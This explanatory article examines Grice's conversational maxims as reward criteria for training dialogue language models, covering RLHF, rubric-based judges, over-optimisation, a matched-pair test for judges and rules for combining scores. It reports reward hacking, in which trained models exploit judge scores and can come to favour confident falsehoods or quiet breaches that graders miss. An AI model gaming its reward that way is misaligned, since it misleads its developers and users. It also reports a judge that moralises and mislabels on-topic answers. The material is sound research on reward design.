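# Grice's maxims as criteria for rewarding dialogue in language models

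## Grice's four maxims and how a dialogue model is rewarded

Grice's four maxims are norms of conversation: say enough and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, keep to the point, and be clear. The philosopher Paul Grice set them out in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), a paper based on his 1967 Harvard lectures, and linguists still use them to explain how people convey more than their words say. A dialogue model is a language model trained to answer people in conversation, like the one behind a chatbot. Part of that training uses a reward, which is a number the model is trained to increase. The maxims are an obvious candidate for what the reward should measure because they read like a short description of a good answer, although Grice wrote them for a different purpose and rewards can go wrong in well-documented ways.

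### The cooperative principle and its maxims

Grice started from a dispute about logic. Words such as "and", "or" and "some" seem to mean more in ordinary talk than the matching symbols mean in formal logic, and philosophers disagreed over whether ordinary language or formal logic was at fault. Grice thought both sides were mistaken in supposing that the meanings differ, and that they made this mistake by neglecting the conditions under which people converse.

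Grice's account depends mainly on the premise that conversations are usually, to some degree, joint efforts. The participants accept a purpose, or at least a direction, which may be set at the start or emerge as they talk. This leads to the cooperative principle, that a speaker should contribute what the accepted purpose requires at that point. Grice sorted the more specific maxims under four headings, with names that echo Kant, and gave each one a parallel from everyday life.

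| Heading | Maxims | Parallel outside talk |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the exchange requires. Give no more than that. | Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects four, not two or six. |
| Quality | Try to say what is true: nothing you believe false, and nothing you lack adequate evidence for. | A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt. |
| Relation | Be relevant. | A cook who is mixing ingredients does not expect an oven cloth, though it may be welcome later. |
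| Manner | Be clear: avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, be brief, be orderly. | A helper makes plain what he is contributing and gets on with it. |

Grice had doubts about his list that matter when it is used to grade answers. He was unsure that the second maxim of quantity belonged there, since surplus information might only waste time and the maxim of relation might already rule it out. He also saw a case for keeping it, because a surplus can confuse hearers or mislead them into looking for a point behind it. "Be relevant" raised questions he found exceedingly difficult, such as how relevance shifts during a conversation and how people legitimately change the subject. He did not give the maxims equal weight. A long-winded speaker gets milder criticism than a liar, and Grice considered taking the ban on falsehood off the list because the other maxims seem to apply only once a speaker has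 met it. He left politeness out, and he conceded that he had taken too narrow a view by writing as if the only purpose of talk were to exchange information efficiently.

### How hearers use the maxims

In Grice's theory, the maxims explain implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without saying it. In his simplest example, a driver is standing beside a car that will not move. The driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver can reason as follows.

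1. The passer-by has said only that a garage exists nearby.
2. Nothing suggests that the passer-by has stopped cooperating, so the remark is presumably relevant.
3. It would not be relevant if the passer-by thought that the garage was shut or had no petrol.
4. So the passer-by must think that the garage is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell.
5. The passer-by knows that the driver can work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it.
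6. So the passer-by has conveyed that the driver can probably get petrol there.

Hardly anyone goes through these steps consciously. Grice required only that a hearer be able to replace the intuition with an argument of this kind. The maxim of relation supplies the second step, and without it the inference does not start.

Grice distinguished several ways a speaker can fail to fulfil a maxim. A speaker may violate a maxim quietly, and is then liable to mislead. A speaker may also opt out, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". Or two maxims may clash. For example, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "somewhere in the South of France". The answer gives him less than he needs, but a fuller one would have gone beyond the speaker's evidence, so he infers that the speaker does not know the town.

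The remaining way is flouting, in which the speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the hearer looks for a further meaning. Grice's example is a letter of reference for a pupil applying for a job in philosophy. The teacher says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. He has not opted out, since he wrote the letter, and he knows both the pupil and that the reader wants more information. He must therefore mean something he is reluctant to write, which is that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Irony works in the same way. When a man says "X is a fine friend" of someone who everyone present knows has betrayed him, the statement is so plainly false that his hearers take him to mean the opposite.

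In all these cases the maxim is a premise in the hearer's reasoning. Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, argues that readers often forget this because they take "cooperative" in its everyday sense of "helpful". Her counterexample is a real exchange from a university party. Someone asked a newly hired poet what sort of poetry he wrote, and the poet snapped back, "Name me six poets." The reply was rude and unhelpful, but the hearer could use the maxim of relation to see its clear meaning, which was that someone who knew nothing about poetry had asked a question not worth answering. Davies reads the principle as a description of what happens in conversation, not advice on how to converse better. She reads the maxims as principles that speakers uphold to varying degrees, with a wide grey area between keeping one and breaking it.

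Davies's targets include an early attempt to apply Grice's maxims to a machine, the spoken dialogue system that Bernsen and colleagues described in 1996. The system broke down whenever users asked it questions, so they designed its side of the dialogue so that users would not need to ask any. They took Grice's maxims to serve the same purpose, preventing requests for clarification. Davies objects that following the maxims does not require a speaker to be explicit. Grice was instead trying to explain how people understand one another when they leave things out. She acknowledges that Bernsen and colleagues were open about borrowing only the parts they found useful.

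Grice wanted to show that following the maxims is reasonable as well as usual, though he admitted he was uncertain whether he could, so the descriptive reading leaves out part of his view. Kasmirli, in *Conversational implicature*, proposes to answer several standard objections by treating the framework as normative, but then finds a serious flaw in the revised theory too. Philosophers also dispute whether conversation needs a common purpose.

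Even on a normative reading, the maxims serve a different purpose in a reward. Hearers presume that a speaker is cooperating and use the maxims to work out what the speaker means, whereas a grader uses them to judge whether the speaker cooperated. A grader who considers only the literal words will fail the reference letter on quantity and the ironist on quality, though both conveyed their meaning. In Grice's scheme, quiet breaches do the harm, because the hearer goes on trusting the speaker. A reward can penalise only the breaches that the grader detects, so training on it can be expected to remove blatant breaches but leave quiet ones, or even favour them where they raise the score.

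### From preferences to a reward

In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, as a video game supplies points. A good answer earns no such points. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person chooses the better of two stretches of behaviour, and the system learns a reward from many such choices.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three stages. The contractors first wrote model answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the researchers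 trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, $r$. They fitted it so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one a person would choose:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to choose either one. They should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time when it leads by two.

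The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Evaluators preferred the answers of the largest resulting model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

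The score is only a rough measure of good conversation, though. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and they had to guess what users wanted because they had not written most of the prompts. The reward model also gives a single overall score, so nobody can tell whether an answer lost points for being false or for being long. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their trained models still made up facts and sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

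Rubrics offer a way to take the verdict apart. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, here by marking each criterion as met or unmet. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, every prompt has its own rubric and every criterion carries a weight $w_k$. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds criterion $k$ met and 0 when it does not, then for a rubric of desirable properties

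$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first two earns 0.8. A rubric may also list undesirable properties, and an answer earns their weight by avoiding them. The training algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and shifts the model towards those that score above the group's average. Rubrics suit a Gricean approach because they can include a criterion for each maxim, and a developer can look up which ones an answer failed.

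### Over-optimisation

A reward model or a judge only approximates what people want, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. Over-optimisation means training so much on an imperfect measure that the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

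The curves had a simple shape. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. When the researchers optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which it erodes. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Under reinforcement learning the second term was $\beta \log d$, which gives a slower decline. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. A penalty for drifting, of the kind that Ouyang and colleagues used, did no more than stopping early would have done, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

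One likely reason the true score falls, rather than levelling off, is that the model's answers drift during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model was trained only on the starting model's answers, so its scores become less accurate as training produces answers of a different kind. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the true score plus well-behaved independent noise, the true score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score.

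Later work has found the same pattern in quite different set-ups. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they over-optimise too, along a curve of the same form. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so controlling length may not be enough to enforce the maxim of quantity. More data improve the results, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put the best attainable gain at roughly $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$ for $M$ comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of $K$. They tested the dependence on data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model without training it further. By the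 formula alone, that five-hundredfold increase in data raises the best attainable gain by about 40%.

Models can over-optimise rubric rewards too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with a weak judge and had a stronger judge regrade its answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weak judge's rose to 72%. The stronger judge is also a model, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally and so could not explain the decline. Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion is a fixed target. This helped in part in their science runs, where dropping about half the criteria reduced the drop from the peak score to 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 without dropout. *RubricArmor*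 (2026) describes a complementary approach, which repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose result bears most directly on Grice, separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. A better judge greatly reduced the errors but did not fix the gaps. They trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then had a panel of three leading models evaluate it. Grading by the rubric, the panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Comparing answers without the rubric, it favoured the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Nobody wrote the rubrics with Grice in mind, but the ratings closely match his categories. Training made answers follow the first maxim of quantity better, but the second maxim of quantity and the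 maxims of quality and relation worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the make-up of the rubrics is to blame, though their evidence is correlational. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. But five of Grice's nine specific maxims forbid something, so a rubric faithful to them has to put much of its weight on checks for errors and unwanted content, which rubric writers find hardest to write.

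To reward a dialogue model by Grice's maxims, developers have to write criteria that a judge can apply, have the judge score answers against them, combine the scores into one number and train the model on it. They then have to test the trained model on each maxim separately, with a measure not used in training, because the combined score can rise even if the model gets worse on one maxim.

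## Writing the maxims as criteria and testing the grader

Grice's maxim of relation, "Be relevant", does not specify whether an answer should be relevant to the last question, the topic or the user's reason for asking, so two graders could both follow it and still disagree. Before a grader can score answers against the maxims, someone has to define what counts as keeping or breaking each one.

### From maxims to requirements

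Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, rewrote each of Grice's maxims as two requirements on a response.

| Maxim | Grice, in brief | Miehling and colleagues, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Say as much as the exchange requires. Say no more than that. | Give a sufficient amount of information. Leave out unnecessary details. |
| Quality | Say nothing you believe false. Say nothing you lack adequate evidence for. | Be factual, with evidence where possible. Reflect what the speaker knows to be true. |
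| Relation | Be relevant. | Address the other person's statements directly and helpfully. Keep to the current topic, without unnatural shifts. |
| Manner | Avoid obscurity and ambiguity. Be brief and orderly. | Be clear, unambiguous and well organised. Use language suited to the recipient's level. |

They also added two maxims of their own, benevolence (causing no harm and not going along with harmful requests) and transparency (being open about what the speaker knows, can do and is willing to discuss).

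The maxim of relation needed the most work. In the paper's example, a user asks what it costs to own a home and then explains that they meant tax. An answer about down payments and closing costs does not address the request. A remark about the merits of land value tax is still about taxes, but it shifts the conversation away from what the user wanted. Asking which tax the user means satisfies both requirements, because it addresses the request and does not shift the conversation. A grader who applies these requirements will therefore also reward a model for asking when a question is unclear, which can't be inferred from the words "be relevant".

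A judge needs the requirement explained with examples. The prompt for directness describes what passes and what fails, gives two examples of each, and then presents the conversation so far and the answer to grade. In one failing example, someone asks who Jennifer Aniston's hairdresser is, and the reply describes Aniston's hair without naming anyone. The judge returns "yes" or "no" with a short explanation.

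The rewriting also changes what the maxims mean. Grice forbids saying what you believe to be false, so an honest mistake does not break his maxim, but it does fail a requirement to be factual. The manner criterion omits "be brief". The relation criterion now includes being helpful, which is the everyday sense of cooperation that Davies warned against reading into Grice. Including helpfulness may improve the reward, since developers want helpful answers, but the relation score now measures helpfulness as well as relevance.

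Written definitions help human graders too. In *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), which simulates health conversations between parents and teenagers, two annotators labelled communication mistakes in 12 dialogues. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussing their differences and writing a definition of each mistake, they labelled 12 more dialogues, and kappa rose to 0.70. The samples are tiny, and the discussion may have helped as much as the definitions.

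### How well models applied the requirements

Miehling and colleagues then tested how well language models could apply the requirements. They did not test whether models follow the maxims in their own answers, because the importance of each maxim varies with the context. They sampled 1,000 excerpts from a public set of conversations between people and an assistant, and two of the researchers labelled 50 of them by hand. Three models, Mistral's Mixtral and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each labelled every excerpt five times, with different examples in the prompt each time. The labels covered 12 requirements, including five for the two new maxims. The researchers left out honesty because checking it requires comparing an answer with the model's internal state.

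The larger Llama model was most accurate on benevolence and least accurate on whether the language suited the recipient. Its accuracy across the requirements was lowest in conversations where, by its own labels, someone had gone along with a harmful request. In one of these, a user asked which wires to cut to mess with a car's engine, and the assistant suggested some. The model labelled the answer off-topic, though it was plainly on topic, and explained that the assistant should not give instructions for damaging an engine. Miehling and colleagues blame safety training, which they think makes models moralise about things unrelated to harm. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

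Fifty labelled conversations, divided among 12 kinds of violation, are too few to show how large this effect is, and current judges are much stronger than these three. But the error matters for training. If a judge fails an answer on four criteria because of one fault, training penalizes that fault four times as heavily as the developer intended, and the scores indicate three problems that do not exist. Using a separate prompt for each requirement does not prevent this, because Miehling and colleagues did so and the error still occurred.

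### Choosing the form of a criterion

Graders seem to agree more easily on a checklist than on a scale. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) describes simulated patients for training medical students. Pairs of annotators rated 12 dialogues from 1 to 5 for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and barely agreed. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. A judge and human evaluators agreed more on a checklist-style exam score, reaching 0.41 over 67 dialogues and 0.85 in the simpler exam stations. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale, because fluency is vaguer than an exam checklist however it is scored.

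Yes/no labels leave out detail that could be useful in training. If every answer to a prompt passes a criterion, that criterion has no effect, even if some answers pass easily and others barely. A developer can recover some of the detail by splitting a maxim into several narrow yes/no criteria and counting the passes. A developer can also use labels that record the direction of the fault. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) describes its labels as binary, but its prompt for quantity offers three: the answer omits critical information, has the right amount, or includes unnecessary details. With those labels, a developer can see whether a model is becoming curt or padding its answers.

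In *The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (2024), Krause and Vossen survey 78 papers that apply the maxims to language technology and warn that simplified or binary readings may miss much of what the maxims cover. Some projects also drop a maxim. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), people gave yes/no labels for quality, quantity and manner to each turn of 30 conversations with a shopping chatbot. They had no label for relation, though they marked where the customer changed the topic.

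A general criterion such as "no unnecessary details" applies to every prompt but leaves the judge to work out what is necessary. A criterion written for one prompt, such as "states the fee" for a question about renewing a passport, settles part of that in advance. But someone has to write such criteria for every prompt, and the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied show how easily they turn into lists of things to include.

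In *Amulet*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) hoped that the maxims would be a useful middle ground between the two. They gave GPT-4o the 12 requirements of Miehling and colleagues and had it pick the better of two answers in long conversations, using datasets that already recorded which answer was preferred. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted a verdict as correct only if the model chose the preferred answer both times. On all four datasets, using the maxims was 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than simply asking which answer was better. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on one dataset, the two methods were about equally accurate.

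The maxims did better as a tie-breaker. Ramnath and colleagues first had the judge compare what each turn was doing, such as asking, thanking or offering, and used the maxims only when the verdict changed with the order of presentation. Accuracy rose on all four datasets, but it could not have fallen, because they had counted ties as errors. On one dataset, the maxims broke ties correctly in 2.8% of all cases and incorrectly in 4.0%. On the other three, they broke more ties correctly than incorrectly.

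A Gricean grader may often disagree with people's preferences and still be right, because people sometimes prefer an answer that breaks a maxim. Correcting for this is one reason to use the maxims. But when agreement is poor, a developer needs other evidence that the grader is right.

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a further weakness of general criteria when judging debates that draw on retrieved evidence. "Quality" in such a debate can mean factual accuracy, support from the evidence, valid reasoning or usefulness to the argument. Judges who combine these in one score may agree that an answer looks plausible even if they checked different things. A sensible compromise is to keep the maxim as a heading and write specific checks under it.

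In *A First Step towards Dialog Simulation with Grounded Dialog Graphs*, Ginn, Pauk and colleagues built a rubric from the maxims that covers single claims, single turns and whole dialogues. It has ten yes/no checks for problems in claims and turns, and ratings from 1 to 5 for dialogues. Forty-one annotators applied it to 105 simulated conversations about cooking and 32 from an earlier dataset.

The overall ratings and the claim-level labels conflicted. Annotators rated the cooking dialogues as more efficient overall than the machine-written dialogues from the earlier dataset (4.02 against 3.09), but marked more of the assistant's claims in them as unnecessary (9.8% against 7.1%). Ginn and colleagues suspect that a claim can look unnecessary in its own turn but be relevant to another. The two sets also differed in topic, length and the model that wrote them, so their explanation remains a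 guess.

A grader needs the earlier turns to detect repetition or an ignored question. The simplest approach is therefore to reward the latest answer, judged in the context of everything before it. This still undervalues a claim whose use becomes clear only later.

### Criteria that overlap

A rambling answer can fail on both manner and quantity. Miehling and colleagues separate the two by using quantity to judge which pieces of information an answer contains, and manner to judge how efficiently it conveys them. A grader can identify a manner fault by checking whether words could be cut without losing any information, and a quantity fault by checking whether a whole piece of information could be cut without loss to the user.

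Quantity and relation are harder to separate. Grice had doubts about the boundary, and the annotators of the cooking dialogues had trouble with it too. Ginn and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When both annotators flagged a problem with a claim, their agreement on the type of problem was only 0.46 for "irrelevant" and 0.29 for "unnecessary".

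When criteria in a reward overlap, any fault they share gets hidden extra weight. Overlap matters less when people are only describing a conversation. The simplest fix is to assign each fault to one criterion and tell the judge to ignore it under the others.

### Flouted maxims and useful implicature

A judge that scores only the literal words will penalise some good answers, including ironic ones. Under Miehling and colleagues' prompt for relation, a response fails if it is "too indirect". Grice's passer-by directs a driver who has run out of petrol to a garage but doesn't mention petrol himself, so a strict judge could fail him. He could pass by adding that the garage is probably open and selling petrol, but the driver has already inferred that. Training on such a score would push a model to spell out what its users can infer, making its answers longer but no more informative.

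Literal scoring also passes some bad answers. If the passer-by knows that the garage is shut, his sentence is still true, so a judge that checks only literal truth will give it full marks on quality. But the sentence implies that the garage is open, so the driver walks to a closed garage.

Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that their maxim labels do not directly extend to humour or sarcasm. A judge may also fail to notice when a speaker is flouting a maxim. Krause and Vossen describe a 2017 experiment in which sentiment-detection software often misread texts that researchers had edited to flout maxims. They also cite 2023 work in which the best language models matched people on many kinds of implied meaning but had trouble when a speaker violated social norms. Those systems are old now, so a developer would have to test the current judge.

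One remedy is to have the judge first write down what a reasonable reader would take the answer to convey, and then score that. But a generous judge can find a hidden point in any evasive answer. Grice required that the hearer be able to support such an inference with an argument. A developer could make the judge write out that argument, using only the conversation and common knowledge, before giving credit for anything unstated. For some answers, such as the dose of a medicine, the developer may still want to require a literal statement.

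Readers' expectations also vary between cultures. Pawar and colleagues warn that indirectness, elaboration or hedging may be appropriate in one community yet violate maxims based on Western norms, so they compare models only within a country.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

The obvious way to check a grader is to ask people. Jwalapuram (2017), in *Evaluating Dialogs based on Grice's Maxims*, collected dialogues from popular chatbots and asked people to judge them on the maxims, to find out whether such judgements correlate and could measure dialogue quality. But users may not notice every kind of violation.

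For *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), Panfili, Duman and colleagues at Amazon had 23 regular users of the company's voice assistant, Alexa, talk to it in a laboratory in 2019 and rate its responses from 1 to 5. The researchers then looked for possible violations of the maxims in 2,279 exchanges. They counted 471 violations of relevance (one sentence in the paper gives 428), with a mean rating of 2.86, and 109 of manner, with a mean of 3.56. Users gave higher ratings to the 135 violations of quantity, with a mean of 4.15, and the seven of quality, with a mean of 4.71.

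One of the seven was Alexa's statement that the highest point in Seattle is Mount Rainier, which is about three hours' drive away. The participant, who lived in the area, gave it a 5. Users also tolerated excess. One gave a 5 to a response containing the whole first paragraph of a Wikipedia article, while another gave a 2 to a response that named only one kind of banana. Participants disliked being interrupted, so Panfili and colleagues proposed a further maxim, that the human has priority.

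Seven cases are too few to support a general claim about falsehood, and people may be warier of today's chatbots. Still, a reward based on these ratings would have strongly discouraged irrelevance but done little to discourage errors or padding. Comparing a judge's scores with users' ratings would not reveal the same weaknesses in the judge, because the ratings share them.

Trained annotators with written definitions are a better standard, and two projects have compared model judges with such annotators on each maxim. Pawar and colleagues used a small Llama model to label about 1.1 million answers to questions from Reddit, with a separate prompt for each maxim. Two annotators then marked 150 of its labels per maxim as correct or incorrect. Ginn and colleagues compared labels from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, with their annotators' labels.

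| Maxim | Pawar and colleagues: labels that each annotator accepted | Ginn and colleagues: agreement between GPT-5.2 and annotators (AC1) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 71% and 82% | Incomplete answer 0.75; repetitive claim 0.83; unnecessary claim 0.33 |
| Quality | 94% and 92% | Problematic claim 0.95 (also covers manner) |
| Relation | 51% and 73% | Irrelevant claim 0.99 |
| Manner | 71% and 84% | Dense or confusing answer 0.995 |

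Both columns probably make the judges look better than they are. Pawar and colleagues showed the annotators the judge's label before asking whether it was correct, which makes it easy to agree. Ginn and colleagues counted GPT-5.2 as agreeing if any one annotator agreed with it, and many of the problems were rare, so a judge that seldom reported them would usually have been right. Even under that lenient rule, agreement on whether a claim had any problem was 0.04, barely above chance.

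Relation ranks last in one column and near the top in the other. The models differ greatly in strength, and the criteria are also very different. Ginn and colleagues asked whether a single claim was relevant to answering the question. Pawar and colleagues told their annotators that a relevant answer addresses all aspects of the question and never strays from it, which includes completeness, part of the maxim of quantity. A judge's reliability on a maxim therefore depends on how the criterion is worded and whether it applies to a single claim or a whole answer, as well as on the judge.

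The audit by Pawar and colleagues reports a high figure for quality, but they acknowledge that their label does not measure factual correctness. They instruct the judge to mark an answer as adhering to the maxim if it provides explanations, and as violating it if the model "expresses guesswork" or states facts without explanation. The judge can therefore pass a well-explained falsehood and fail an honest "I'm guessing, but", even though the annotators' instructions counted appropriate hedging in an answer's favour. Reward models already tend to penalise hedges, and using this label as a reward would add to that tendency.

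Agreement between judges is weaker evidence still. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, leading models agreed strongly with one another, especially within the same family, but their consensus differed most from the official scores on quality. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) shows how such agreement can lead to a poor choice of judge. Its strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human annotations at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style, on 50 samples. The researchers then trained with a far smaller and cheaper judge, partly because its scores agreed with Claude's. Some of the models they trained on judges' scores learned to exploit those scores.

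### A matched-pair test

Ordinary conversations make poor test material because their faults occur together. An evasive answer, for example, is often vague and incomplete too. A developer can separate the maxims by writing pairs of answers that differ on only one. These pairs could answer a question that Miehling and colleagues use, how much it snows in New York in December, for which they give an average of about 4 to 6 inches.

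| Maxim under test | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: enough | "About 4 to 6 inches." | "You might see some snow." |
| Quantity: no more | "About 4 to 6 inches." | The same, plus a sentence on the city's snow-removal budget |
| Quality | "About 4 to 6 inches." | "About 14 to 16 inches." |
| Relation | The correct figure, plus a sentence on snow in January | The correct figure, plus an equally long sentence on museums |
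| Manner | The correct figure and a note that it varies, in plain order | The same facts in a tangled sentence of equal length |

Both answers in the relation pair deliberately include something the user did not ask for. Adding an off-topic sentence to only one of them would also change quantity, and replacing the figure with something off-topic would leave the question unanswered.

The test then takes six steps.

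1. Write at least 50 pairs for each row, on varied topics. Write extra pairs for quantity, where GPT-5.2 did worst. Small language models struggle there too: in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), their average accuracy on the two quantity maxims peaked at 0.59.
2. Have two people who do not know the intended fault say which maxims separate each pair. Rewrite or discard the pairs on which they disagree.
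3. Have the judge score every answer on every criterion, several times. If it compares answers side by side, run both orders.
4. For each altered maxim $i$ and each criterion $j$, compute the average drop in score from the better answer to the worse one:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{p=1}^{n_i}\left[g_j(\text{better}_p) - g_j(\text{worse}_p)\right]$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of pairs for maxim $i$, and $g_j$ is the judge's 1 or 0 for criterion $j$, as in the rubric formula. A good judge has values near 1 where $i$ and $j$ match and near 0 elsewhere. A large value where they don't match means that a fault under one maxim is also lowering the score under another. If the judge detects the fault in 40 of 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.
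5. Add control pairs in which both answers should score the same. One kind sets a plain answer beside one that implies the same thing. For example, "No, it's warm there" and "It's warm there" both answer someone who asks whether to pack snow boots for Miami. Another kind puts equally relevant answers in a harmless and a harmful conversation, to check for the error that Miehling and colleagues found. Run everything again without the written criteria, since badly worded ones can make a judge worse.
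6. Keep some pairs back, and build new ones from the model's own answers as training proceeds, because its mistakes will change.

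## Combining four scores into one reward

A judge that passes the matched-pair test scores each answer separately on each maxim, but reinforcement learning needs a single number. The rule for combining the scores determines whether clear, relevant prose can make up for a false statement. Grice thought lying was worse than rambling but never said how much worse, so the developer must decide how heavily to weigh each.

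### Sums, minimums and gates

Let $s_k$ be the score for maxim $k$, from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A developer can use the weighted sum of the scores as the reward, use the lowest score, or add a gate that sets the reward to zero when an answer scores below a threshold $\tau$ on an essential criterion such as quality.

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k s_k \qquad\qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_k s_k$$

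$$R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases} \sum_k w_k s_k & \text{if } s_{\text{quality}} \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weighted sum is the usual choice, mainly because it gives partial credit. An answer that improves on any one maxim gets a slightly higher reward, so the model can learn from answers that are still mostly bad. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues make this case in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Llama model on weighted criteria drawn from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. It earned 71.7% of the available reward on rubrics held back from training and improved on four reasoning tests unrelated to those documents. This shows that a weighted sum can train a useful model, but not that it works better than the other rules.

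Taking the minimum of the four scores keeps a high score on one maxim from making up for a low score on another, since only the lowest counts. But it treats all faults alike, so a true answer in clumsy prose can score as low as a fluent but false one. It also gives no credit for improving any score except the lowest, and if the judge mistakenly gives one low score, that score determines the whole reward.

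A truthfulness gate is closer to Grice, who suspected that the other maxims apply only once a speaker has met the ban on falsehood. Answers that score above the gate's threshold are still rewarded according to the weighted sum. However, near the threshold, a tiny change in the judge's score can eliminate an answer's entire reward.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. Someone asks whether a museum is open on Mondays, when it is closed. One answer is confident and wrong: "Yes, it opens at ten." The other is right but hedged and wordy: "I think it may be closed on Mondays, though I'm not certain, so it could be worth checking." In this example, the judge cannot look up the opening hours and scores quality by how well founded an answer sounds. This score is the answer's apparent quality, and its true quality is the score it would get from a judge that knows the facts.

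| Score (invented) | Confident wrong answer | Hedged right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Apparent quality | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| True quality | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Relation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Manner | 0.95 | 0.6 |

The rewards come out as follows, with the confident wrong answer first in each pair.

| Rule | Using apparent quality | Using true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.86 against 0.76 | 0.74 against 0.80 |
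| Minimum | 0.80 against 0.60 | 0.30 against 0.60 |
| Gate on quality at 0.5, then equal weights | 0.86 against 0.76 | 0 against 0.80 |

With apparent quality, the wrong answer gets the higher reward under every rule. No choice of weights could change that, because the wrong answer scores at least as well as the right one on all four maxims. A stricter gate can make the problem worse, since at a threshold of 0.78 the wrong answer passes and the right one gets no reward.

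When the quality score is accurate, all three rules favour the right answer. Under the sum, if the other three maxims share the remaining weight equally, the right answer wins once quality has more than about 16% of the weight. The gate widens the right answer's margin from 0.06 to 0.80, but only because the judge measures quality well.

### An early hand-written reward

Researchers were combining scores for good conversation well before rubrics came into use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) aimed to fix two problems with chatbots trained to predict the next line of dialogue. They tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know," and two of them talking together could get stuck, each repeating "See you later."

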